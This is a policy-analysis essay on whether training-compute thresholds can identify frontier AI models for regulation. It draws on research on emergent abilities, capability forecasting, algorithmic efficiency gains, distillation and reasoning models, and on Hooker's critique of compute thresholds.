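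Defenders of relative definitions can answer the more serious objection by leaving known dangers to other laws. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says one advantage of an epistemic element is that regulators could deal with unknown risks separately and handle familiar ones more precisely. Brundage and colleagues accept that their definition misses systems with dangerous abilities but poor general scores, and suggest adding thresholds for specific risks. Meeting any one of these would be enough for a system to be covered. Anderljung and colleagues leave dangerous narrow models to other laws, but say those laws urgently need changing wherever they do not clearly cover people who build such models on purpose.

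American law already makes a similar division for physical substances. The chemicals list deals with what is new, while the Federal Select Agent Program, which Van Arsdale and Frazier also discuss, regulates particular biological agents because they threaten public health. Those agents would still need regulation if scientists discovered a more dangerous one.

The answer works if the second law exists by the time a model leaves the frontier category. That law would need a critical-capability definition, and testing for dangerous capabilities is difficult, so a relative definition only postpones the problem. It is better suited to choosing which models to examine first than to deciding which ones must keep their safeguards.

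A fixed compute threshold does not have this gap, because a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP stays above a 10^26 threshold however many better models follow it. But if the threshold is meant only to identify models that regulators do not yet understand, a model should no longer be covered once they understand it, yet it remains covered under a fixed threshold.

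## Why compute was chosen when dangerous capabilities could not be predicted

The largest training runs of 2023 help to explain why the American threshold was 10^26 FLOP, but not why anyone wanted a threshold in FLOP. Anderljung and colleagues made the case for one in July 2023, three months before Executive Order 14110. Their argument is spread over the body of their white paper and an appendix on definitions. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

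1. The models that need special regulation are those that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.
2. Some precautions have to start before or during training.
3. Nobody has a reliable way to tell, before training, which planned models will have such capabilities.
4. Developers know before training roughly how much compute they will use. The figure is objective, and models trained with more compute tend to have broader and stronger capabilities.
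5. So a regulator may treat training compute above some amount as a sign that a model could be dangerous.

Compute thresholds are meant to address what a model can do, but they define frontier AI by how a developer plans to build it. The justification is that nobody can predict dangerous capabilities. If somebody could, a law might use that prediction instead.

### From "does" to "could"

As far as Anderljung and colleagues could tell, no model in 2023 had dangerous capabilities, so a rule that applied only to models with them would have covered nothing. A rule could cover the whole next generation if it also applied to models that *could* have such capabilities.

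Almost any large model could be dangerous in a loose enough sense, so "could" needs a limit. The appendix requires "good reason to believe" that a model might have dangerous capabilities, and would exempt models with "no reasonable probability" of having them, but it gives no figure for either phrase. An expert might give a planned model a 2 per cent chance of being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and the white paper doesn't specify whether that is enough. With a compute threshold, the developer only has to compare the model's training compute with the threshold. This is convenient, but it also lets legislators adopt a threshold without deciding how much risk they will accept.

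The main argument for acting early is that models can spread quickly. Thieves can steal a model before release, and a stolen model is very hard to get back. When Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, people posted the parameters on several websites within a week. The white paper also suggests precautions that only make sense before or during training, such as using small experiments to predict what the full model will do, or testing it more often as training proceeds. The need to act early therefore justifies basing duties like these on a criterion that developers can apply in advance, but it doesn't justify doing the same for the paper's many proposals about release.

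Compute can be used to estimate the risk of dangerous capabilities even if no one can predict which models will have them. Similarly, an insurer can't say which young drivers will crash but can still charge young drivers more. The insurer, however, has records of crashes. In 2023 there were plenty of records linking compute to scores on exams and puzzles, but none linking it to the ability to cause a catastrophe, because according to the white paper no general model had that ability. Anderljung and colleagues reasonably inferred the link between compute and danger from the link between compute and general capability, but nobody had observed the link to danger.

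They wrote that they had no "definite recommendation" on how to identify potentially dangerous models in advance, and that any definition would probably be over-inclusive. They also expected that a fixed threshold would need to be lowered as algorithms improved.

### The same number as an exemption

The white paper's suggested exemption for models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP implies that no model below that threshold has a reasonable probability of being dangerous. This is a stronger claim than saying that models above the threshold could be dangerous, which leaves open what smaller models can do.

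If nobody can predict which models will be dangerous, it is hard to be sure that models below the compute threshold are safe. By 2023, people had used models of that size without discovering the kind of dangerous capabilities described in the white paper, which gave some reassurance. But that experience was with the methods of 2023, and it would become less reliable as a guide if methods improved.

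Anderljung and colleagues also worried that a developer might publish a model from below the threshold and that someone else might then train it further, past the threshold. They suggested minimal rules for publishing models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold compute. A blanket exemption below 10^26 FLOP would prevent such rules. A clear exemption was enough to reassure small developers, but if it was also a claim that models below the threshold were safe, it needed an expiry date more than the threshold did.

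### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The white paper's main evidence that capabilities are unpredictable came from work on "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper plots published results for several model families against training compute. On many tasks, scores stayed near the level of random guessing as compute rose many times over, and then climbed steeply.

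Arithmetic is the best-known case. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10^23 FLOP, five times as much. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

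Another test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM later succeeded at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP without the changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed. Even with GPT-3's results available, its developers had misjudged what was needed to pass the test.

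Some ways of using models also start to help only at large scale. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step did not improve its answers until training compute exceeded about 10^23 FLOP. A developer who had tried the technique only on smaller models would have concluded that it was useless.

The results in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" support the claim that developers could not foresee particular abilities, but they also weaken the case for a compute threshold. The abilities appeared at between about 9 × 10^19 and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a nearly 30,000-fold range, and the same ability could need several times more compute in one model family than in another. Wei and colleagues say that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed and may fall with better data. Nothing in their findings points specifically to 10^26 FLOP, which is 40 times the training compute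 of the largest model they discuss.

### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose the answer to a sum has k digits, that each digit is one token, and that the model's loss on each digit is L. The probability of getting one digit right is then e^(−L). If the digits are independent of one another, the probability of getting them all right is:

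accuracy ≈ (e^(−L))^k = e^(−kL)

The three researchers acknowledge that the digits are not really independent, but the formula reproduces the shape of the published curves. The figures below are invented and show five models, each with half the loss of the one before, answering sums with five-digit answers.

| Loss per digit | Chance that a given digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
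|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily from the first model to the last, while the share of fully correct answers starts near zero and then rises sharply. The weakest model gets only about one sum in 3,000 right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test, and a researcher might conclude that it couldn't do arithmetic at all.

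Schaeffer and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size instead of jumping. When they marked whole answers right or wrong but asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of the claimed emergent abilities. More than 92 per cent of those abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both of which give a model full marks or nothing. The paper rescored multiple-choice tasks on which the LaMDA models had shown apparent jumps, using the probability the model gave to each option, and the jumps disappeared. It also produced sudden "abilities" in image-processing networks, where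 nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, having found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the small models' loss was improving even while their scores stayed flat. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, and that one could not tell from the improvement in loss at what scale the score would start to rise.

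*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives some reason to think that scoring methods do not fully explain sudden jumps in ability. Its experiments measured models' performance on MMLU and a similar set of questions, C-Eval, over the course of training, using three scoring methods, two of them continuous. Under all three, performance began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level. If that is right, there are real tipping points, but they depend on loss. A developer with a better method could reach the same loss, and perhaps the same ability, with less compute.

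In reply to the mirage argument, Anderljung and colleagues say that all-or-nothing measures, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, are often the ones that matter. They add that nobody knows in advance which smooth measure will predict the result that matters. If a model multiplies where it should have divided, its error could be measured as one wrong operation or as an answer that is off by a factor of a million, and the two measures would lead to different forecasts.

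This reply seems right for weapons. A laboratory procedure with five difficult steps is much like a sum with five digits, because one mistake can ruin the result, although a person may notice a failed step and try again. A model could therefore go from almost useless to quite useful with a modest improvement in its reliability at each step, even if nothing mysterious happens inside it. The mirage argument offers little reassurance about sudden danger, but it does suggest that measuring the right thing in small models might reveal the danger in advance.

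### Forecasting an ability before training

Researchers have since tried to predict performance on ordinary benchmarks, with uneven results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on whether a model's pretraining loss predicts its performance on particular tasks. Performance closely fitted a linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

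Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more successful. Working at Apple, they ran 130 training experiments and tested the models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They skipped the loss and predicted accuracy straight from compute:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

Here Q is the share of correct answers (adjusted for guessing where necessary), C is training compute, and A and α are positive constants fitted separately for each benchmark. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches 100 per cent. The team fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points,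 on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems.

That is accurate enough for many purposes, but two features of the design limit what the study can show about emergence. The largest models had about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 1/2,500 of the American threshold. More importantly, Krajewski and colleagues excluded from the fit any model that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores were too noisy. Their method therefore needs models that already have some of the ability, but a regulator most wants a forecast when the small models seem to have none.

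van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tackle exactly this case. If small models fail every problem, the researchers make the problems easier by giving hints. They may show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of the words hidden. A third method lets a stronger model influence each token that the weaker one chooses. With enough help, even weak models get some answers right, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints grow. The researchers fit one S-shaped curve to compute and hint level together, then read off what it predicts for a much larger model with no hints at all.

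The researchers tested this on Delphi, a series of models that differ mainly in scale. Without hints, the models scored close to zero on GSM8K until training compute reached about 10^22 FLOP. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP, and hints from a stronger model that had seen the solutions, the researchers predicted the score of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP to within 3 percentage points. Its actual score was 25.9 per cent. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP barely improved it. Across several families of models and three benchmarks (GSM8K, a mathematics competition and a set of very hard expert questions), hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

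This forecast spans a thousandfold increase in compute, starting from models that could hardly do the task. If the method worked equally well at larger scales, a developer could forecast the abilities of a 10^26 FLOP model from models trained with 10^23 FLOP. The forecast is the best evidence here against the claim that nobody can predict specific abilities. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention dangerous capabilities among the things such forecasts might help safety teams anticipate.

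None of these studies forecasts a dangerous capability, however, and doing so would be hard. The hints come from worked solutions or from a model already much better at the task. A complete set of worked solutions for biological weapons would be dangerous, and few people could safely write or hold it. Giving hints also requires a test, so someone must have thought of the ability in advance.

Forecasts also work best when the large model is a scaled-up version of the small ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same pretraining loss have matching capabilities even when their size and design differ, provided that the training data stays the same. A developer that improves its data between models, as most presumably try to, can't rely on this match. Further training after pretraining adds uncertainty because models with similar compute can end up with very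 different abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates something close to the best performance that models with a given amount of pretraining compute reach after this further training, instead of predicting one model's score. That may suit regulators better than an exact forecast, because a rule about what a model "could" do concerns an upper limit.

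The claim that nobody can predict a model's abilities has become too strong for abilities that researchers can test with known questions and answers. It still seems true of the abilities that frontier AI laws address. If those become predictable too, Anderljung and colleagues' argument for compute will be weaker, because they adopted compute as a measure for lack of a better forecast.

### Practical reasons for choosing compute

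Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, and Pistillo and colleagues give mainly practical reasons for regulators to use compute as a proxy. Compute is known in advance, hard to hide, hard to cut without making the model worse, and expensive.

Outsiders can check a claim about compute without seeing the model or learning anything about its design or data. Cloud companies already record how many hours each customer uses their chips for billing, and an inspector could estimate the size of a training run from those records. Checking a claim about capability takes much more access, which developers have been reluctant to give, and two competent evaluators may still disagree about the result.

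Training compute is also harder to manipulate than a capability test score. With a given method, a developer that cuts its training run to stay below the threshold usually gets a less capable model. A developer that wanted a low test score might be able to train its model to do badly on that test and little else. But Pistillo and colleagues also describe ways around a compute threshold, such as splitting a run into parts, outsourcing some of it or moving to a country with weaker rules, and cite estimates that changes made after pretraining can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Heim and Koessler nevertheless recommend counting only pretraining compute, partly because later training usually used about 1 per cent as much. That recommendation, made in 2024, would be hard to defend for a model that received much of its training after pretraining.

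A compute threshold exempts most small developers because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $70 million, and for a 10^25 FLOP run about $7 million. A company that can spend $70 million on one training run can presumably pay for safety tests, and a university laboratory will rarely approach the threshold. This protection weakens as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost about $13 million after five years.

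Most of these advantages are unrelated to danger. A threshold in megawatt-hours of electricity would provide several of them nearly as well, since developers can plan their electricity use, meters record it, and it is expensive. Compute is the better choice because it is more closely connected with what a model can do. If that connection failed, a compute threshold would still be cheap to administer and easy to check, but it would no longer identify the models people were worried about.

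### Whether a filter can be imprecise

Compute is only loosely connected to risk, as supporters of compute thresholds admit. Sara Hooker, a co-author of the 2023 white paper, later questioned compute as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler think her criticism lacks nuance, but they too call compute a "very crude proxy". Compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 (an invented figure) and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

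They propose using the threshold only as a filter, with light duties based on crude measures and costly or permanent duties based on better ones. They compare this with how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks. The agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a fuller assessment only if it does.

A compute threshold covers some harmless models, but this is a much smaller problem if crossing the threshold only triggers testing. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, four of which are dangerous, and ten models are above the threshold, including three of the dangerous ones. The developers of the other seven pay for tests they didn't need. If the tests are good, those developers face no further requirements, and most people would think finding three dangerous models justified the cost of the seven unnecessary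 tests.

Testing only the models above a compute threshold misses any dangerous model below it. Heim and Koessler expect other laws to deal with some of these models. Pistillo and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold to leave a safety margin for improvements after pretraining. If those improvements can have the same effect as 30 times more compute, a regulator worried about what a 10^26 FLOP model can do would set the threshold at about 3 × 10^24. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of that size costs a little over $2 million, so a threshold low enough to catch these models would also cover many of the smaller developers it was supposed to spare.

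The filter argument works well for testing and reporting duties, where a mistake wastes some of a developer's time and money. It works less well for the duty to protect a model from theft during training, which was one of the main reasons for wanting a criterion that applies in advance. That duty can't wait for the results of a second stage, so during training compute alone determines which developers have it. Heim and Koessler accept a few precautions on this basis, provided that developers can drop them if they later prove unnecessary. That seems a fair compromise, since a company that has spent $70 million on a model already has good reason to guard it, but it works only if the law lets developers drop the precautions.

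## How closely training compute tracks capability, and why the link weakens

Researchers have measured how training compute relates to general capability in hundreds of models. Those measurements are much less useful for judging whether a generally capable model is also dangerous, which is the question that matters for the laws.

Training compute tracks capability imperfectly for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability. A regulator can correct for that by lowering the threshold, though the rule will then cover more developers. Models trained with the same compute also differ widely in capability, and no threshold can correct for that.

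### Compute and benchmark scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU multiple-choice test, while allowing for when the model came out and who developed it. They fitted this equation:

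ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score, adjusted for guessing, and C is training compute in FLOP. The remainder is specific to the individual model. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, so ten times as much compute multiplies those odds by about 2.2. That raises a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent, and a score of 20 per cent to about 36 per cent.

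Differences in compute accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences between developers for about 14 per cent. Nearly half of the variation remained unexplained. Among ten major developers, compute accounted for 45 per cent of the variation.

Even models that the same company released in the same period varied widely in how efficiently they used compute. Mertens and colleagues calculated that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th percentile to get the same score. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then of two such models, one with ten times the compute of the other would score higher about 87 per cent of the time, and one with twice the compute only about 63 per cent of the time. Some of the variation probably reflects specialisation, since a model tuned for programming may do badly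 on a general test.

Mertens and colleagues reach a much stronger conclusion about the best models, that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of their performance. They got this figure by dividing the scores of two models into the parts of the equation: Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model of the last. The figure therefore doesn't describe variation between models.

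It also depends on a guess about GPT-4.5's training compute. Developers of large proprietary models seldom publish the number of parameters or training tokens, so Mertens and colleagues used a website's estimates, which imply about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, puts GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. Pistillo and colleagues give a figure for GPT-4 that works out at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have used about 2 × 10^26, a twentieth of the website's estimate. With that number and the same slope, extra compute would account for roughly three-quarters of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, compared with more than 100% under the website's estimate. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the website's estimates and still found that compute was the main driver at the frontier, so that conclusion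 probably holds even if the exact percentages are wrong.

Compute can explain so much about capability at the frontier and so little elsewhere because the differences in compute vary in size. When compute grows several hundredfold or more, its effect outweighs a 41-fold spread in efficiency, whereas efficiency matters more between models with similar compute. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP therefore separates very large models from small ones quite well, but it gives almost no indication of whether a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP is more capable than one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

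The relationship also looked flatter among larger models. For the major developers, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 1.10 among models below the median compute and by only 0.47 among those above it. Each half contained just 61 models, and the compute figures are least reliable for the larger models. Errors in these figures flatten a fitted line, so the true difference between the halves may be smaller.

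A single test is a narrow measure, and it stops being useful once models approach full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into one scale. The team came from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

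score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent, and α describes how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used no information about compute, yet the estimated capabilities rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

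To find the slope of that line, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in a family share a training recipe. On average, ten times as much compute added about 0.39 points. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so the gain from a tenfold increase equals a little over a third of the difference between them. But each family had only four models, and the steepest of the three slopes was about 1.7 times the shallowest.

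Much of the scatter seems to come from what developers do after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* reports that models fresh from pretraining often score lower than others that used less compute, while the best scores reached after further training rise with compute much more consistently. Compute is therefore a better guide to the best performance developers can get from a model than to how well a given model performs, although the best results so far may understate what someone will achieve later.

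### From general capability to a particular danger

Different abilities tend to improve together, which is the main reason to expect a generally capable model to be good at dangerous tasks too. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number in the study by Ho and colleagues accounted for 81 per cent of the variation on average. It also accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of models' "time horizon", the time a person needs for the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate.

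Anthropic's Claude models did better than their general capability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The researchers took this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things.

Mertens and colleagues found that compute predicted a narrower skill less well. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, models from the same developer differed in efficiency by a factor of 186, compared with 41 on the general test. Helping with a biological weapon is a narrower skill still. A developer might try to remove it by leaving virology papers out of the training data, without much effect on the model's general scores. Compute is unlikely to predict that ability better than it predicts mathematics.

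Neither study measured how much models help with weapons. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning and often lack realism. A high score on the combined scale is therefore a reason to test a model for dangerous abilities but can't replace that test.

A model can also be dangerous without being generally capable. Pistillo and colleagues describe MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. Researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, and in under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new compounds predicted to be at least as deadly. Pistillo and colleagues warn that useful models in some scientific fields need so little compute that a threshold could not practically restrict them.

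### Algorithmic progress

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute by improving the training method, the model's design or the data. Ho and colleagues used their capability scale to estimate how fast this happens. After accounting for growth in compute, they found that better methods raised the best models' scores by about 0.30 points a year. By their estimate of how capability rises with compute, achieving the same gain through compute alone would take about six times as much, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

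The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the slope is. The first two Llama families gave central estimates of fivefold and fourfold a year, and the third gave 20-fold. Accounting for all the uncertainty, Ho and colleagues put the range at 1- to 50-fold a year. A 2024 study by Ho and others had estimated about threefold a year. Mertens and colleagues found that improvements shared across the field reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last periods of their data. The midpoints of those periods are a little over 19 months apart, which works out to about 3.5-fold a year.

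Estimates are much higher for "catch-up" progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, estimates that it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Developers who are catching up have advantages the leader lacked, such as knowing that the goal is possible and learning from the leader's model.

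If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is:

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
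| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a model with the capability that justified the 10^26 threshold would fall below the EU's 10^25 threshold in a little over two years. The result in the bottom row is hard to believe, which shows the danger of extending a high rate too far. It implies that in three years a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with less than a hundredth of the compute of the Commission's small example model (3.8 billion parameters). The calculation also assumes that progress is equally fast at every scale, which Ho and colleagues lacked the data to check.

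Averages may be the wrong figures for a regulator worried that some model below the threshold can help build a weapon, because the most efficient model then matters more than the typical one. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest training run that reached a modest score of 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Among the major developers, it fell 50-fold over the period, from about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to 2.5 × 10^21. When they included small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Picking the smallest run favours lucky and unusually specialised models, so these figures overstate general progress, but a dangerous model could be unusual in the same way.

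According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, whatever the best models can do is likely to be widely available within a year, through open models that run on a personal computer.

One way to deal with drift is to write the threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts the FLOP count for better methods. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency, but they note that there is no agreed way to calculate it. After three years, assuming sixfold yearly efficiency gains instead of threefold would make the threshold eight times lower in raw FLOP.

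### Distilled, reused and enlarged models

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress because a distilled model's own training compute doesn't include the compute its teacher used.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that some such shortcuts, distillation and related ways of reusing a trained model, can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A capability that normally takes 10^26 FLOP might then take only 10^25. They estimate that enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it saves between 20 and 76 per cent. The same capability would then take between 2.4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold.

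Ordinary fine-tuning appears to matter less for general ability. Pistillo and Villalobos found that it raised performance by about 2 per cent on average once it used more than 14.4 per cent as much compute as the original training. It can improve performance much more in narrow areas such as mathematics. They warn that all these estimates come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes.

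Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators adjust for the savings. If a model trained with these savings took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a regulator applying the full tenfold adjustment would treat it as a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model. The adjusted count would be a better proxy but a less simple one. A regulator could check the original figure against a cloud company's billing records, but the adjusted figure depends on knowing which other model the developer learned from and how much that helped. A developer that had collected another company's outputs without permission would have strong reason to hide it.

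### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

After pretraining, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process rewards successful attempts. This has produced "reasoning models", which write out their working at length before they answer. These models complicate the link between training compute and capability because developers can improve them without a larger pretraining run, either by adding reinforcement learning or by letting them work longer on each answer.

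GPT-5 is the clearest example of the weakening link between training compute and capability. Until then, each major GPT release had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. The exact numbers are uncertain.

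On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. At the average rate at which they found scores rise with compute, a gain that large would have required about 28 times as much training compute, but OpenAI apparently used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. A threshold between the two amounts would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one. Counting reinforcement learning towards the total would not have changed this, because Epoch's comparison already covers all training compute.

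GPT-4.5 doesn't show that pretraining had stopped working. tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of one another, to estimate what more pretraining should achieve, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4's score plus the predicted gain from ten times more compute is 1.99, close to GPT-4.5's actual score of 2.09. OpenAI had found that post-training gave it more improvement for the money. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute again, so GPT-5 may be an exception. Even one exception among the leading models is a problem for a rule that uses compute to identify them.

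Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models out of their main analysis because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they included them, training compute was still the largest influence on progress at the frontier, but its share fell.

Pistillo and Villalobos roughly estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation per answer can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A 10^24 FLOP model with that much extra computation per answer might therefore match a 10^26 FLOP model using the normal amount. On mathematics and programming, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times the normal computation can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

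Using more computation per answer would make little financial sense for a company with millions of users, since it would pay the extra cost every time. An attacker might need only a few good answers, and getting them this way would be much cheaper than training a large model. However, the essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) doubts that a model at GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times the computation, because gains from existing techniques level off and researchers need time to find better ones.

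*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers counting inference compute toward the threshold, and finds that whether a model exceeded it would then depend partly on how people used the model. The same model could fall below the threshold when answering a student's question and above it when working for a week on a hard problem. A developer could not know before training which users would take the model over the threshold.

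### Hooker's critique and the replies

Hooker (2024) raised many of these problems in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, an early and influential attack on compute thresholds. She argued that existing thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She led Cohere's research arm at the time, and Cohere based its own policy primer on her essay.

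Her main evidence is that small models increasingly beat large ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, does worse than Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion. BLOOM, with 176 billion, does worse than Aya 23 8B, which also has 8 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, she found that a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

These comparisons support her view less than they seem to, because they are based on parameter counts instead of compute. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens uses as much compute as one with 120 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. Some of the small models that beat large ones may therefore have had more training compute than their size suggests. The 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found is better evidence for her view, because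 they measured compute.

Hooker also argues that no government has justified the number it chose for its threshold. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and to memorise more of their training data, which can expose private information. But these harms appear far below 10^25 FLOP, so they don't justify a threshold there. She concludes that thresholds are precautionary, aimed at unknown future risks, and that governments should say which risks they mean.

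Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, respond to the weakening link mainly by arguing that a threshold only has to work as a filter. They also expect the relationship between compute and risk to change gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. So far the change has been fast but not abrupt. Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress roughly doubled in speed around April 2024, though their method for detecting such changes often raises false alarms. A forecast made in September 2024 from the old trend would have only slightly underestimated the following year's models.

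A stronger reply is that the most capable models still tend to use the most compute. In *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, Transformer argued that although small models sometimes beat large ones, frontier language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. New dangers would therefore probably appear first in the largest models. GPT-5 is an exception to this pattern, but the tendency over several years still has good support, because the top models of 2025 used far more compute than those of 2022. Transformer also acknowledged that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, might mark a shift away from training compute as the main determinant of capability.

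The two sides are partly talking about different models. Transformer discusses where a dangerous capability first appears, and compute is a reasonable guide to that. Hooker's small models matter more for what happens afterwards, when models trained with less compute gain the same capability. A threshold could identify the first model able to help a novice make a weapon and still miss most of the models that can do so two years later.

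Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentage of the models released each year, and would add other measures of risk. The moving threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would not track danger because it would define frontier models relative to other models released that year.

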